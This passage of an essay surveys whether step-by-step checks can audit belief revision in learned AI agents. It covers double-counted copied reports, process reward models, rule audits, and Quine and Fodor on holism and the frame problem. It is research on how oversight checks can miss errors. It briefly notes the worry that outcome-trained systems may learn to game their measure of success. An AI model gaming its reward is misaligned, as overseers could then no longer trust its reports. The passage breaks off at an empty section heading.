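# Can Local, Step-by-Step Checks Audit How Learned AI Agents Revise Their Beliefs?

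## What belief revision is and what a local check can see

Belief revision is the change in an agent's beliefs when it takes in new information. Logicians, philosophers and computer scientists have long studied it, mostly for idealised reasoners and databases. It matters more in practice now that language models read documents, run searches and act on the results, because the people responsible for these systems need to know whether the systems revise their conclusions correctly when they get new evidence. These systems are learned agents, meaning that their behaviour comes from training on data and no programmer wrote down their beliefs. Overseers therefore tend to inspect small pieces, such as one step of written reasoning, one answer, or one rule the agent seems to follow. Errors can also lie in how the pieces fit together, and it is an open question how well inspecting individual pieces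 can reveal them.

### What counts as a belief in a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words, numerals or punctuation marks. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how it does this in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called self-attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "sat" can come to encode that "cat" was its subject. The model uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. They are temporary, unlike the weights, which are the lasting numbers tuned in training.

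Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. To turn a model into an agent, developers wrap it in a program that treats certain outputs as commands (search for this, run that code, send this message), carries them out and adds the results to the text the model reads. The weights usually stay fixed while the agent works, so when a search result arrives, any revision it prompts takes place in the activations and shows in what the model writes and does next.

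There is no single place to look up a model's belief, so researchers measure it in different ways. They can ask the model for a probability and use its answer. They can compute one from its output probabilities, as *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) does by averaging the probabilities the model gave the tokens of its own answer. Or they can estimate one from the model's activations, usually with a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from them. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes on its activations classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 percent. Below, an agent's credence means the probability it assigns to a statement, measured in any of these ways.

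The readings can differ. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with internal signals across 10 tasks and 30 models and found only weak agreement from case to case. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that activations in Google's Gemma 3 27B just before the answer predicted both the model's stated confidence and the confidence computed from its outputs. The two predictions relied largely on separate information, as if each kind of confidence reflected only part of a richer internal signal. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues trained probes on a forecasting model, and the probes' estimates matched the model's actual success rate much better than its stated probabilities did.

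*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 differently framed questions about the same unknown, for 500 cases in each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They used some of the answers to infer a single number per case, the model's supposed belief, and then used that number to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the withheld answers correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, and stated probabilities were fairly good measurements of the inferred number. Weak models did much worse. The 30-model comparison also found closer agreement in stronger models, so the two results conflict less than they first appear to. But Smolin and Wilder tested outputs only against other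 outputs, so their result does not establish what a probe would find. An auditor can reasonably start with a strong model's stated probabilities, but the verdict on a weak model may depend on which measure of belief the auditor chose.

Philosophers still dispute whether any of this counts as belief. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world internally, but they find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have stable dispositions to act. *Are language models rational?* (2024) cautions that people may learn about the world by querying a system that merely stores the information, even if none of its internal states is knowledge. An audit can go ahead without settling this dispute, because it needs only credences that respond to evidence and affect behaviour, and a standard for how those credences ought to change.

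### What logic leaves open

Logic alone does not supply that standard. Suppose an agent that runs a small waterworks believes that the pump is running (p), that the valve is open (q), and that water reaches the tank if both are true (if p and q then r). It then gets a reading that no water is reaching the tank (not-r). These four statements cannot all be true. The agent can restore consistency by giving up any one of p, q, or the conditional and keeping everything else. It could also give up more than one of them, or doubt the reading.

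Formal theories of belief revision add principles, chiefly that the agent should change as little as possible, but dropping any one of the three looks like an equally small change. The right choice depends on what else the agent believes, for example that a technician serviced the pump this morning, that the valve's sensor has failed twice this year, or that there are roadworks over the pipe. This kind of revision is called holistic updating. Any belief may bear on any other, and the right change depends on the whole set. The best-known versions of the idea come from the philosophers W. V. Quine and Jerry Fodor.

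The online essay *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* points out that a bird flying past the office is no evidence about the price of gasoline. It describes an agent's model of the world as many small submodels with few connections, and most observations change only a handful of them before the effect dies out. This is an expectation about how efficient agents must work, and the essay says that nobody has the exact algorithm for large models. Even if the expectation is right, an overseer still has to find out which submodels an observation affects, and in the waterworks example the first guess could easily leave out the roadworks.

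### Bayes' rule and the copied report

With credences in place of plain beliefs, a revision has a definite size. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 0.1 is odds of 1 to 9. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E, the rule is:

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

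The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

An agent might start with a credence of 0.1 that a company's chief executive has resigned. Two news outlets then report that she has. Each outlet, working alone, would report the resignation 90 percent of the time if it had happened and 10 percent if it had not, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 9. The first report raises the odds from 1:9 to 9:9, a credence of 0.5, and the second raises them to 9:1, a credence of 0.9.

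That is correct if the two newsrooms checked the story separately. Suppose instead that the second outlet reprints whatever the first publishes. The second report will then follow the first whether or not anyone has resigned, so it adds no evidence and the credence should stay at 0.5. In general, the second factor in the calculation has to be the likelihood ratio of the second report *given the first*, which depends on how the second report came about.

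| How the second report arises | Its likelihood ratio, given the first | Credence after both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reporting | 9 | 0.90 |
| Reprints the first half the time, otherwise independent | 0.95 / 0.55 ≈ 1.7 | 0.63 |
| Always reprints the first | 1 | 0.50 |

Each update looks correct when checked separately. A report with a likelihood ratio of 9 should move a belief from 0.1 to 0.5, and a second report with the same ratio should move it from 0.5 to 0.9 if the two reports are independent. The error comes from a dependence between the reports, which neither step shows.

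This example simplifies an older one. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) describes radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands had died in the Chernobyl disaster. Someone who hears all three becomes much more confident that this is true, and should become less confident on learning that the reports came from one source. Heckerman was criticizing how MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, handled uncertainty. Its method attached a fixed strength to each rule and treated the reports the same way whether or not they shared a source.

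Some language models sometimes make the same mistake. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed models false claims about invented people, backed by either one news report or three identical reprints from different outlets. Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21% of the claims with one report and 90% with three reprints. For the small model Llama 3.2, the share rose from 6% to 71%. A note that all the reports were one wire story made no significant difference to either model, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims once it had the note. Rewording may make the problem worse. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that when the evidence contained no conflicts, models preferred one source paraphrased several times to several distinct sources.

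Those experiments have no exact right answer, since nobody can say precisely how far three reprints should move a reader. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) uses cases that do have one. Two sources issue three reports each on a hidden yes-or-no fact, every report is correct with probability 0.65, and the prompt states how strongly the reports of one source depend on each other. When the three reports were pure copies, and so worth one report, Claude Haiku 5.5 with its reasoning mode switched off weighed them as about 2.9. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exact, even at intermediate levels of dependence where three agreeing reports are worth about 1.7 independent ones. Strong models can evidently do the calculation when they are told the dependence, but in ordinary work nobody tells them.

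A smaller experiment comes closer to ordinary work. One clinical trial often yields several papers, and *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep track of which papers share a trial. When asked directly which of two papers came from an independent trial, GPT-5.5 was right in all 10 calls for each of three drug questions. When asked in separate calls to weigh the evidence, it marked a second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all 5 calls for each question. In later cases, an instruction to group papers by trial removed the error. The experiment covered only three questions, and the model never contradicted itself within one train of thought because the calls were separate. Still, an overseer who tested only whether the model could recognise papers from the same trial would have missed the error.

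### The window of a check

A local check tests one inference, output or rule using only a limited part of the agent's beliefs or reasoning, called the check's window. What the check can find depends as much on its window as on how carefully someone runs it.

A check on an inference tests whether the conclusion of a single step follows from its inputs. In the resignation case, the window might hold the credence before the report, the report, its likelihood ratio and the credence after. Both steps pass. If the overseer widens the window to include the text of both reports, identical wording may reveal the copying, but a reworded copy may go undetected. The copy detector that Metales and colleagues built on text similarity linked 92 percent of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. To catch reworded copies, the overseer has to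 include in the window where the reports came from.

With agents, that origin can be many steps back. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents that share a model family, a document collection or a tool may supply much less independent information than their three messages suggest. A single agent can also repeat itself. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GraphEcho*, tested agents that explore linked evidence and found that redundant supporting paths increased repetition in every agent they had not retrained, although the effect on the agents' judgements varied by model.

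A check on an output examines only the answer, not the steps behind it. The agent's credence of 0.9 that the resignation happened is consistent with its credence of 0.1 that it didn't. Waiting to see what happened helps little, because one event cannot show that 0.9 was the wrong credence. The error would show up over many such cases, because claims that the agent rated at 0.9 based on a report and its reprint would prove true only half the time. But the overseer would first have to sort the cases by whether their reports share an origin. Otherwise, a large number of cases with independent reports would hide the shortfall.

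A check on a rule examines something the agent applies repeatedly, such as "a report from this outlet multiplies the odds by nine". Such checks work well for rules of logic. If two lines are parallel, they do not meet, and this holds no matter how one learned that they are parallel (Heckerman calls this the principle of detachment) or what else one knows (the principle of locality). Uncertain rules often satisfy neither principle. Heckerman and Horvitz (2013), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, give an example with two urns, one holding one white ball and two black, the other two white and one black. Someone draws balls from one of the urns without putting them back. If the first ball was white, a black second ball doubles the odds that this is the mostly black urn. If the first ball was black, a black second ball proves it. The rule "black ball, so probably the mostly black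 urn" therefore has no single correct strength for an overseer to confirm.

Following a sensible rule doesn't guarantee accurate answers either. Shao and colleagues also told the models to count each source once, a common remedy for double counting. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol complied in all 744 cases where the reports were in fact independent, and their answers got worse, though they had been nearly exact before the instruction.

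### Coherence and accuracy

A set of credences is coherent if it fits at least one probability distribution. Credences of 0.7 that it will rain and 0.5 that it will not are incoherent, because the two must sum to 1. Incoherence exposes an agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets priced at its own credences that loses it money whatever happens. Coherent credences can still be inaccurate, as when an agent has a credence of 0.99 that the Moon is hollow and 0.01 that it is not.

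The copied report can involve either kind of fault. One agent never considers that the second outlet might have copied the first. Its 0.9 fits its other credences and its mistake is about the world, so a coherence test will not detect the mistake however wide the window. Another agent is certain that the second report is a reprint and that a reprint adds nothing, but still arrives at 0.9. Its credences are incoherent, and a check can detect this from the agent's own answers if the window includes its beliefs about both the reprint and the resignation.

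Researchers therefore measure accuracy and coherence separately. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) scored models on whether their answers were true and on whether a model that accepted A and "if A then B" also accepted B. A model can pass the second test even if its premises are false. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that accuracy and coherence are not enough to show that an internal state is a belief at all. It also requires that the state work the same way across subjects and that the model use it.

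### Three positions

Advocates of step-by-step checking hold that an overseer who verifies each inference, with enough of its context in view, will catch most revision errors before they spread. Holists answer that the right revision depends on all of the agent's beliefs, so the result can be wrong even if every step passes. Others want the agent to record its credences and the links between them where people can inspect them. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) gives the example of a home security camera. When the household cancels a parcel order, one recorded credence in the camera's model changes, which in turn changes the estimated chance that the person at the gate is a thief.

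## The case for checking every step

Supporters of step-by-step checking can point to mathematical proof, where it already works. If the premises are true and each line follows from earlier lines by a rule that never leads from truth to falsehood, then every line is true, including the conclusion. The checker doesn't need to understand why the proof's strategy works or have an opinion on whether the theorem is true. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives a small example, in which a proof assumes A, assumes B, repeats A from the first line, and concludes that B implies A. Each line cites the lines it depends on, so the checker can look at very little of the proof at a time.

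Some of this still holds when the premises are uncertain. Suppose a conclusion follows logically from ten premises, and an agent has a credence of 0.99 in each. The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The agent's credence in the conclusion should therefore be at least 0.9. This bound holds however the premises depend on one another, so a checker can use it without knowing the dependences. It weakens as premises are added, and with a hundred premises at 0.99 it falls to zero. An overseer may also be able to check steps that she could not have found herself, which matters if the agent is more capable than she is.

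### Supervising the process

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun of the machine learning lab Ought applied this thinking to AI. They place AI systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers train a system as a whole and judge it by its final results. At the other, developers divide the task into pieces that people can understand and supervise the reasoning in each. People often trust a result because of how someone reached it, even if they haven't seen similar results turn out well. For example, archaeologists date the oldest stone tools from the sediment around them, and date the sediment from minerals that preserve a record of the Earth's magnetic polarity.

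Ought preferred supervising process to supervising outcomes for two reasons. First, a system trained on outcomes may eventually learn to game the measure of success. Second, outcome data are expensive or impossible to get for many important tasks, such as long-range forecasting and policy decisions. The second reason matters more for auditing belief revision. An overseer can judge today whether an agent handled the evidence properly in a forecast about 2050, long before anyone can score the forecast itself.

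The plan depends on the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that people can split hard judgements into small ones that make sense on their own. A designer can split them in advance, or the system can split them as it goes, since choosing the subtasks is itself a task. The hypothesis has to cover difficult questions such as "Should I get this medical procedure?", an example from Stuhlmüller's *Training ML systems to answer open-ended questions*.

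Ought's worked example is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The reviewer clarifies the question, searches for papers, and checks whether each study addresses the question, has subjects who resemble the person, is a randomised trial or an analysis of several, and has an acceptable risk of bias. The reviewer discards any study that fails a check and combines the rest. Each check covers one study at a time, so two papers that report the same trial can both pass, and the reviewer would then count that trial twice when combining them.

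Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that this is far from a great process. The obvious repair is to add a question about shared trials, and Krishna and colleagues found that an instruction of this kind removed the error from their later cases. Much of the appeal of factored cognition is that an advocate can turn any known error in how the pieces fit together into one more piece to check. But somebody has to think of the check first, so the approach offers less protection against errors that nobody has anticipated.

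Stuhlmüller and Byun also question whether the pieces will stay separate. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole replaced more structured ones because they worked better. Once developers tune all the components together for the overall result, a component may no longer do the job its designers gave it, and checking it against that job would then reveal little.

### How a process reward model works

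Researchers have put much of this programme into practice with process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a written solution. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, built one at DeepMind for GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems.

They first showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that was wrong or had to be undone to reach the right solution. They labelled the steps before the marked one as correct and all the others as incorrect. After discarding unreliable annotations, they had 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels. They then trained a language model to predict "correct" or "incorrect" after each step.

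To compare whole solutions, a system has to combine the step scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies them:

score of the solution = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T

Here r_t is the model's probability that step t contains no error, and T is the number of steps. If each r_t is the probability that the step is right given that the earlier steps are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is right. Ten steps at 0.95 give a score of about 0.60, and so do nine steps at 1 and one at 0.60. An overseer who sees only the product can't tell whether many steps are slightly uncertain or one step is very uncertain.

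Uesato and colleagues then used these scores to choose an answer. They generated 96 solutions to each problem, added up the scores of the solutions that reached the same final answer, and picked the answer with the largest total. They compared this with a majority vote. They also tried an outcome-trained reward model, which learns from labels that mark every step of a solution as good if the final answer was right and bad if it was wrong.

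The team measured both wrong final answers and wrong steps behind right answers. Human annotators had to find the wrong steps. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice on every outing, and the solver must work out how many masks he uses every two days. A model trained only on final answers wrote that there are "2 days in a day" but still gave the correct answer, 12.

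| Training | Choice of answer | Wrong final answer | Wrong step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| On final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| On human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| On human-written solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| On human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

With a majority vote, the two kinds of training produced nearly equal rates of wrong answers but very different rates of bad reasoning. An overseer who looked only at answers would have missed the difference. The team's best system, which added reinforcement learning, reduced the rate of wrong answers to 12.7 percent, from 16.8 percent in the best earlier work, and the rate of reasoning errors to 3.4 percent, from 14.0 percent. However, the reasoning error estimates are noisy because annotators often disagreed.

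The best system used the outcome-trained reward model, whose predictions matched the human step labels 85 percent of the time but matched the outcome labels it had learned from only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a good step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. Wrong steps often lead to right answers when an agent weighs evidence. An agent that counts a reprint as a second report still reaches the right conclusion whenever the story is true, so a scorer trained on outcomes could easily learn to give high scores to double counting.

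In 2023, OpenAI applied the method to MATH, a collection of harder competition problems, using 800,000 human labels on individual steps. Its process-supervised model solved 78 percent of a representative subset. This time process supervision clearly beat outcome supervision, and OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* describes the resulting reward model as much more reliable.

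### Finding the first mistake

Later researchers have tested error detection for its own sake. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes a common test, ProcessBench. The checker gets a math problem and a step-by-step solution, and must either find the first error or declare every step correct. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracies on faulty and error-free solutions, so a checker that approves everything scores zero.

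Human labels, or something close to them, still matter a great deal. In a comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the strongest model was trained with additional large-scale step supervision, and a model trained on pseudo-labels (substitutes for real step annotations) scored very low. Process reward models have also had trouble with unfamiliar material. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* cites a 2024 finding that they typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step.

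The task gets harder when the solution is a series of actions. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested step checking on agents that use tools. The best checker, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judged 81.6 percent of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8 percent of cases. The paper suggests that one early mistake causes a run of later ones, and that the later mistakes are easier to recognize than the first is to locate. For an overseer of belief revision, finding the first mistake matters more, because if only a late conclusion is corrected, the early mistake remains and can mislead the agent again.

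The meaning of "correct" is also unsettled for steps after the first error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats the correctness of each later step on its own as ill-defined, so it labels the whole solution up to a given point. Once a partial solution contains an error, every longer version of it does too. This suits a proof but fits belief revision badly, because good reasoners revise their earlier conclusions. If an agent wrongly reached 0.9 on the resignation, then traced the second report to the first and returned to 0.5, its final belief would be right but the label would still be "contains an error". The scoring guide for *VersaPRM* (2025), a process reward model for several subjects, instead allows a good step to correct an earlier mistake.

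### Linking each step to its premises

A step can follow correctly from its premises and still produce a false result. If a solver miscalculates a price as £12 and then doubles it to £24, the doubling is correct but the answer is still wrong. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) call this an accumulation error, and they call a mistake in the step itself a native error.

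Their method makes the dependence explicit by having a language model first pick out each step's premises, the smallest set of earlier steps from which a checker can verify it. The model then checks the step's calculation in isolation and its logic against the premises alone. A program then follows the links through the solution and flags any sound step that has a faulty premise.

In wrong solutions to GSM8K problems, Llama 3.1 70B recognised 12 percent of accumulation errors when it was given the whole solution so far, and 57.5 percent when it was given the premise links. GPT-4o went from 13.2 to 44.9 percent. Part of the gain probably comes from the program, which applies the earlier verdicts mechanically. Mukherjee and colleagues also credit the shorter context, since irrelevant steps can distract a model. The method also produced more false alarms. Llama's accuracy on correct steps fell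 from 96.8 to 88.8 percent, though GPT-4o's fell by less than two points.

The experiment has two limitations. The models date from 2024, and stronger ones may need less help. Planted errors were also easier to find than real ones, so an audit that measures its checkers on planted errors will overestimate their accuracy. With premise links, GPT-4o classified 86.7 percent of steps correctly in GSM8K solutions where the researchers had inserted a mistake, but 65.2 percent in solutions with naturally occurring mistakes.

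Premise links would help an overseer audit belief revision. If a newspaper retracts a report, the overseer could follow the links to every conclusion that depends on it. But the method looks for premises only among the steps the agent has written. In the resignation case, the step from 0.5 to 0.9 depends on the assumption that the second outlet did its own reporting. If the agent never wrote that assumption down, the method can't link the step to it.

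*GPRM* (2026) takes the opposite approach and gives the checker more context. Its process reward model checks whether a step is correct in itself, whether it still serves the original problem, and whether later steps make reasonable use of it. The paper calls this global evaluation, in contrast to a local model that scores each step independently. Because the check depends on later steps, a system must write out a complete continuation before it can judge a candidate step partway through a problem. Even then, the model has access only to what the solution contains.

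### Testing written rules for counterexamples

An overseer can also check a rule that an agent applies repeatedly. In *CogRSI*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this with rules a language model had written for itself about what characters in a story know and believe. In each round, the model studied questions the system had answered wrongly and proposed changes to its rules. The system kept a change if it raised accuracy on fresh questions by a set margin. Two versions of the system also took into account its answers about pairs of stories that differed only in who could see or hear what.

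To test whether the rules were true, the researchers had two other language models each translate every rule into code, with one function for when the rule applies and another for the answer it gives. They ran the code on about 85,000 questions drawn from 6,000 small simulated worlds. In these worlds, characters enter and leave a room, fall asleep, move an object or whisper its location, and the right answers depend on who saw or heard what. A rule counted as invalid if both translations gave the same wrong answer to at least one question. Requiring the translations to agree reduced the risk of rejecting a valid rule because of a bad translation.

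Of the 573 rules that the model proposed, 286 were invalid and 44 were valid. The translations disagreed too much for the audit to judge another 84, and the remaining 159 almost never applied. Selecting rules by accuracy did little to remove the invalid ones. Of the 32 rules that the system kept and the audit could decide, 29 were invalid. In the two versions of the system that selected on accuracy alone, all 14 and all 5 of these rules were invalid. In the two that also used paired stories, 7 of 9 and 3 of 4 were invalid.

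Under one of the kept rules, the reader should assume that A believes B knows about an event if B was present. The rule fails when B was in the room but asleep. The stories used to measure accuracy never had a sleeping character, so testing on them could not have exposed the fault. The paired stories did include sleepers, but none of their questions asked what one character believes another knows, so the rule passed that test too. In all, 116 of the invalid rules failed only in kinds of situations that the accuracy stories never contained.

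The rules still helped. On 800 new pairs of stories, one version of the system got 96.6 percent of pairs right with its own rules and 94.5 percent with a principle written by experts, although the expert principle did better on the main test. The rules seem to have helped because the model used them as loose hints. When Zheng and colleagues deleted the conditions that said when each rule applied, the score fell by only half a point. When they turned the counterexamples into stories, adding the rule changed a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for random stories.

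The audit therefore determines whether a rule is true as written, and it catches faults that accuracy tests miss. It does not measure how often a rule fails in practice, since a single counterexample is enough to reject the rule. It also does not show how the model weighs a rule against the story and its other rules, because the researchers translated and tested each rule alone. The model could still make bad revisions by combining valid rules badly, and an invalid rule may do no harm if the model overrides it at the right moments.

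A similar audit could catch the copied report. The rule that a report from a certain outlet multiplies the odds by nine would fail in a simulated world where one outlet reprints another's reports. But the designers of the worlds would have to include reprinting, just as Zheng and colleagues included sleep.

### Where the rules of inference run out

All of these methods got their best results in mathematics or in simulated worlds with known answers. The main objection to checking every step is that most belief revision lacks the agreement mathematicians have about what follows from what. Two careful analysts can read the same report and disagree about how much it should change their beliefs. OpenAI said it was unknown how broadly its results would generalise beyond mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research on process reward models still concentrates on formal reasoning, where logic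 can settle whether a step is correct.

A defender of step checking can answer that reasoning from evidence also has agreed rules, and that Bayes' rule is as secure as arithmetic. In the resignation case, the credence of 0.9 doesn't follow from the two reports alone. It also requires the premise that the second outlet reported independently. A strict checker would reject the step until the agent stated that premise explicitly, and could then examine it like any other claim.

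This answer shows that a careful step checker need not be fooled by the example, but it moves the difficulty to the premises. Bayes' rule determines how to use a likelihood ratio but not what the ratio is, and no rule of inference establishes that two newsrooms worked separately. The number of such premises also grows quickly, since twenty reports make 190 pairs, any of which might share a source. Whoever runs the check has to decide which pairs to investigate, using general knowledge about the news business that appears in none of the steps.

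Researchers have begun to extend step checking beyond mathematics, and their designs show the difficulties. *PRO-Step* trains a model to check each step's logic and whether the retrieved passages support it. This is an advance for agents that search for information, but a reprint would pass the check because it supports the claim it repeats. In the *VersaPRM* guide, a step counts as good only if a reader can verify it from common knowledge, a simple calculation or a quick reference, and as bad if verifying it takes extensive effort. Tracing a story to its origin often takes that much effort, so a checker trained this way might penalise the step that would have prevented the error.

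In medicine, *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) scores each step of a doctor's note and adds a separate score for completeness. One of its examples is a treatment plan that leaves out an MRI scan. Step scores cannot cover that omission because there is no step to score. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, likewise judges every step and, separately, the protocol as a whole.

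Reliable labels are also hard to obtain. Uesato's annotators had a reference solution, but an annotator judging whether an agent should have moved from 0.5 to 0.7 or to 0.9 has nothing comparable. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that process reward models trained on imperfect labels are vulnerable to bias. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that researchers working on agents often can't tell whether a single action was correct, so they have to estimate this from eventual outcomes. The same approach could work for short-range forecasts, given enough cases to average over. Forecasts about 2050 have no outcomes to learn from, and such forecasts were one of Ought's main reasons for supervising process.

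## The case that belief revision escapes local checks

A step checker can examine any assumption, but only after somebody has thought of it and written it down. Holists argue that no better method of checking will remove this difficulty. In their view, how strongly evidence supports a claim depends on everything else the agent believes, so a check that covers only some of those beliefs may omit one that matters.

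### Evidence and the whole body of belief

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, argued in the early twentieth century that an experiment in physics never tests a hypothesis alone. To derive a prediction, a physicist also needs assumptions about the instruments and the surrounding theory. If the prediction fails, the fault may lie in the hypothesis or in any of these assumptions. Quine extended the claim from physics to all knowledge in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He argued against the idea that each statement has its own sets of possible experiences that would make it more or less likely. Our statements about the world, he wrote, face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body".

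Quine compared science to a field of force that meets experience only at its edges. When an experience conflicts with the field, people have to re-evaluate some statements, and this forces changes in others logically linked to them. They have a wide choice of which statements to revise. They can keep any statement by changing enough of the others, and can even deny what they have just seen by deciding that they were hallucinating. Any statement can also be revised, including the laws of logic. Quine noted that some had proposed giving up the law of excluded middle (either a statement or its negation is true) to simplify quantum mechanics.

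The agent at the waterworks can likewise keep all its beliefs about the pump, the valve and the pipe by concluding that the tank's gauge is faulty. If a second gauge agrees with the first, the agent can suppose that both came from a bad batch. A consistency check will pass each explanation, and an overseer needs to know a good deal about gauges to see that the agent is explaining away the evidence.

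### The frame problem in logic

Researchers in artificial intelligence met a related difficulty when they tried to build reasoning programs. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that decides what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a strategy will achieve its goal. Such a program needs rules about what each action changes. In *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), McCarthy defined the frame problem as the problem of writing these rules without also stating everything that each action leaves alone.

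*The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates it with two rules:

- After Paint(x, c), the colour of x is c.
- After Move(x, p), the position of x is p.

Suppose a red object is in the house, and the program paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. A person would conclude that there is now a blue object in the garden. The rules establish only that the object is in the garden, because they do not rule out that moving it changed its colour. The designer can add "frame axioms", which state that moving an object does not change its colour and that painting it does not change its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so M actions and N properties require almost M × N such axioms. A program with 100 actions and 500 properties would need nearly 50,000.

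Researchers wanted to replace all these axioms with one default: an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this default. If we learn that an object was moved into a pot of paint, we have to drop the conclusion that its color stayed the same, but in classical logic adding a statement never removes a conclusion. Logicians therefore developed systems in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. This took a lot of work, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

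### Fodor's wider problem

Philosophers took over the name "frame problem" for a broader question, and not everyone approved. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls their objections to computational models of mind "merely superficially related". Solving the logicians' problem doesn't solve the philosophers' one. With a default rule, a program leaves a belief alone unless there is evidence against it, but it still has to recognize when something it knows is such evidence.

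The broader question comes mainly from Fodor (1983), in *Modularity of Mind*. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* explains, Fodor separated the systems for perception and language from the central systems that form beliefs. Perception is encapsulated, meaning that it draws on limited information. For example, two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them equal. Belief formation has no such limits, and Fodor compared it to the way scientists confirm theories. He called it isotropic, because anything an agent knows may be relevant to anything else. He also called it Quinean, because how well a belief is supported depends on properties of the whole system of beliefs, such as its simplicity. Whether "the pipe has burst" is a simple explanation, for instance, depends on what else the agent believes. It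 is simple for an agent that also knows of a flooded road and falling pressure across town, because it explains them together.

The Stanford entry illustrates the problem with a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard. The robot must update its record of where the cup is, but not its beliefs about the room's temperature or the teapot. If a spoon was in the cup, the robot must update the spoon's location too. A simple robot could go through its whole database after every action, but one that knew as much as a person could not. Most programs of this kind therefore follow what the computer scientist Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. They update only the parts of the database that represent things known to have changed, so the robot will lose track of the spoon.

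Which facts are relevant to the robot depends on its task, so an instruction to consider only relevant facts is not enough. It matters that the cup is now ready to fill if the robot is making tea, and that the shelf that was under the cup is now exposed if it is cleaning the cupboard. A designer could write rules for each context, but the robot would then have to recognise the context from its relevant features, and it would need a wider context to pick those out. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw this as an infinite regress.

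Fodor returned to the subject in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any of an agent's beliefs may be relevant to whether it should accept a new one.
2. How well a belief is supported also depends on features of the whole set of beliefs, such as its simplicity.
3. A classical computation is local. Each step responds only to the form of the symbols it is working on.
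4. Such a computation can take the whole set into account by going through all of it, but for an agent with human-like knowledge this would take far too long.
5. It can go through less only if something has already picked out the relevant beliefs, and what is relevant depends on the whole set.
6. So no classical computation can, in a reasonable time, revise beliefs as well as the evidence allows.

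One objection is that a process can have access to everything without going through everything. A search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second because it built an index beforehand. The Stanford entry replies that the mystery is how a reasoner works out that it should look up bananas and mandolins rather than anything else, not how it retrieves the results quickly.

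### From computing to auditing

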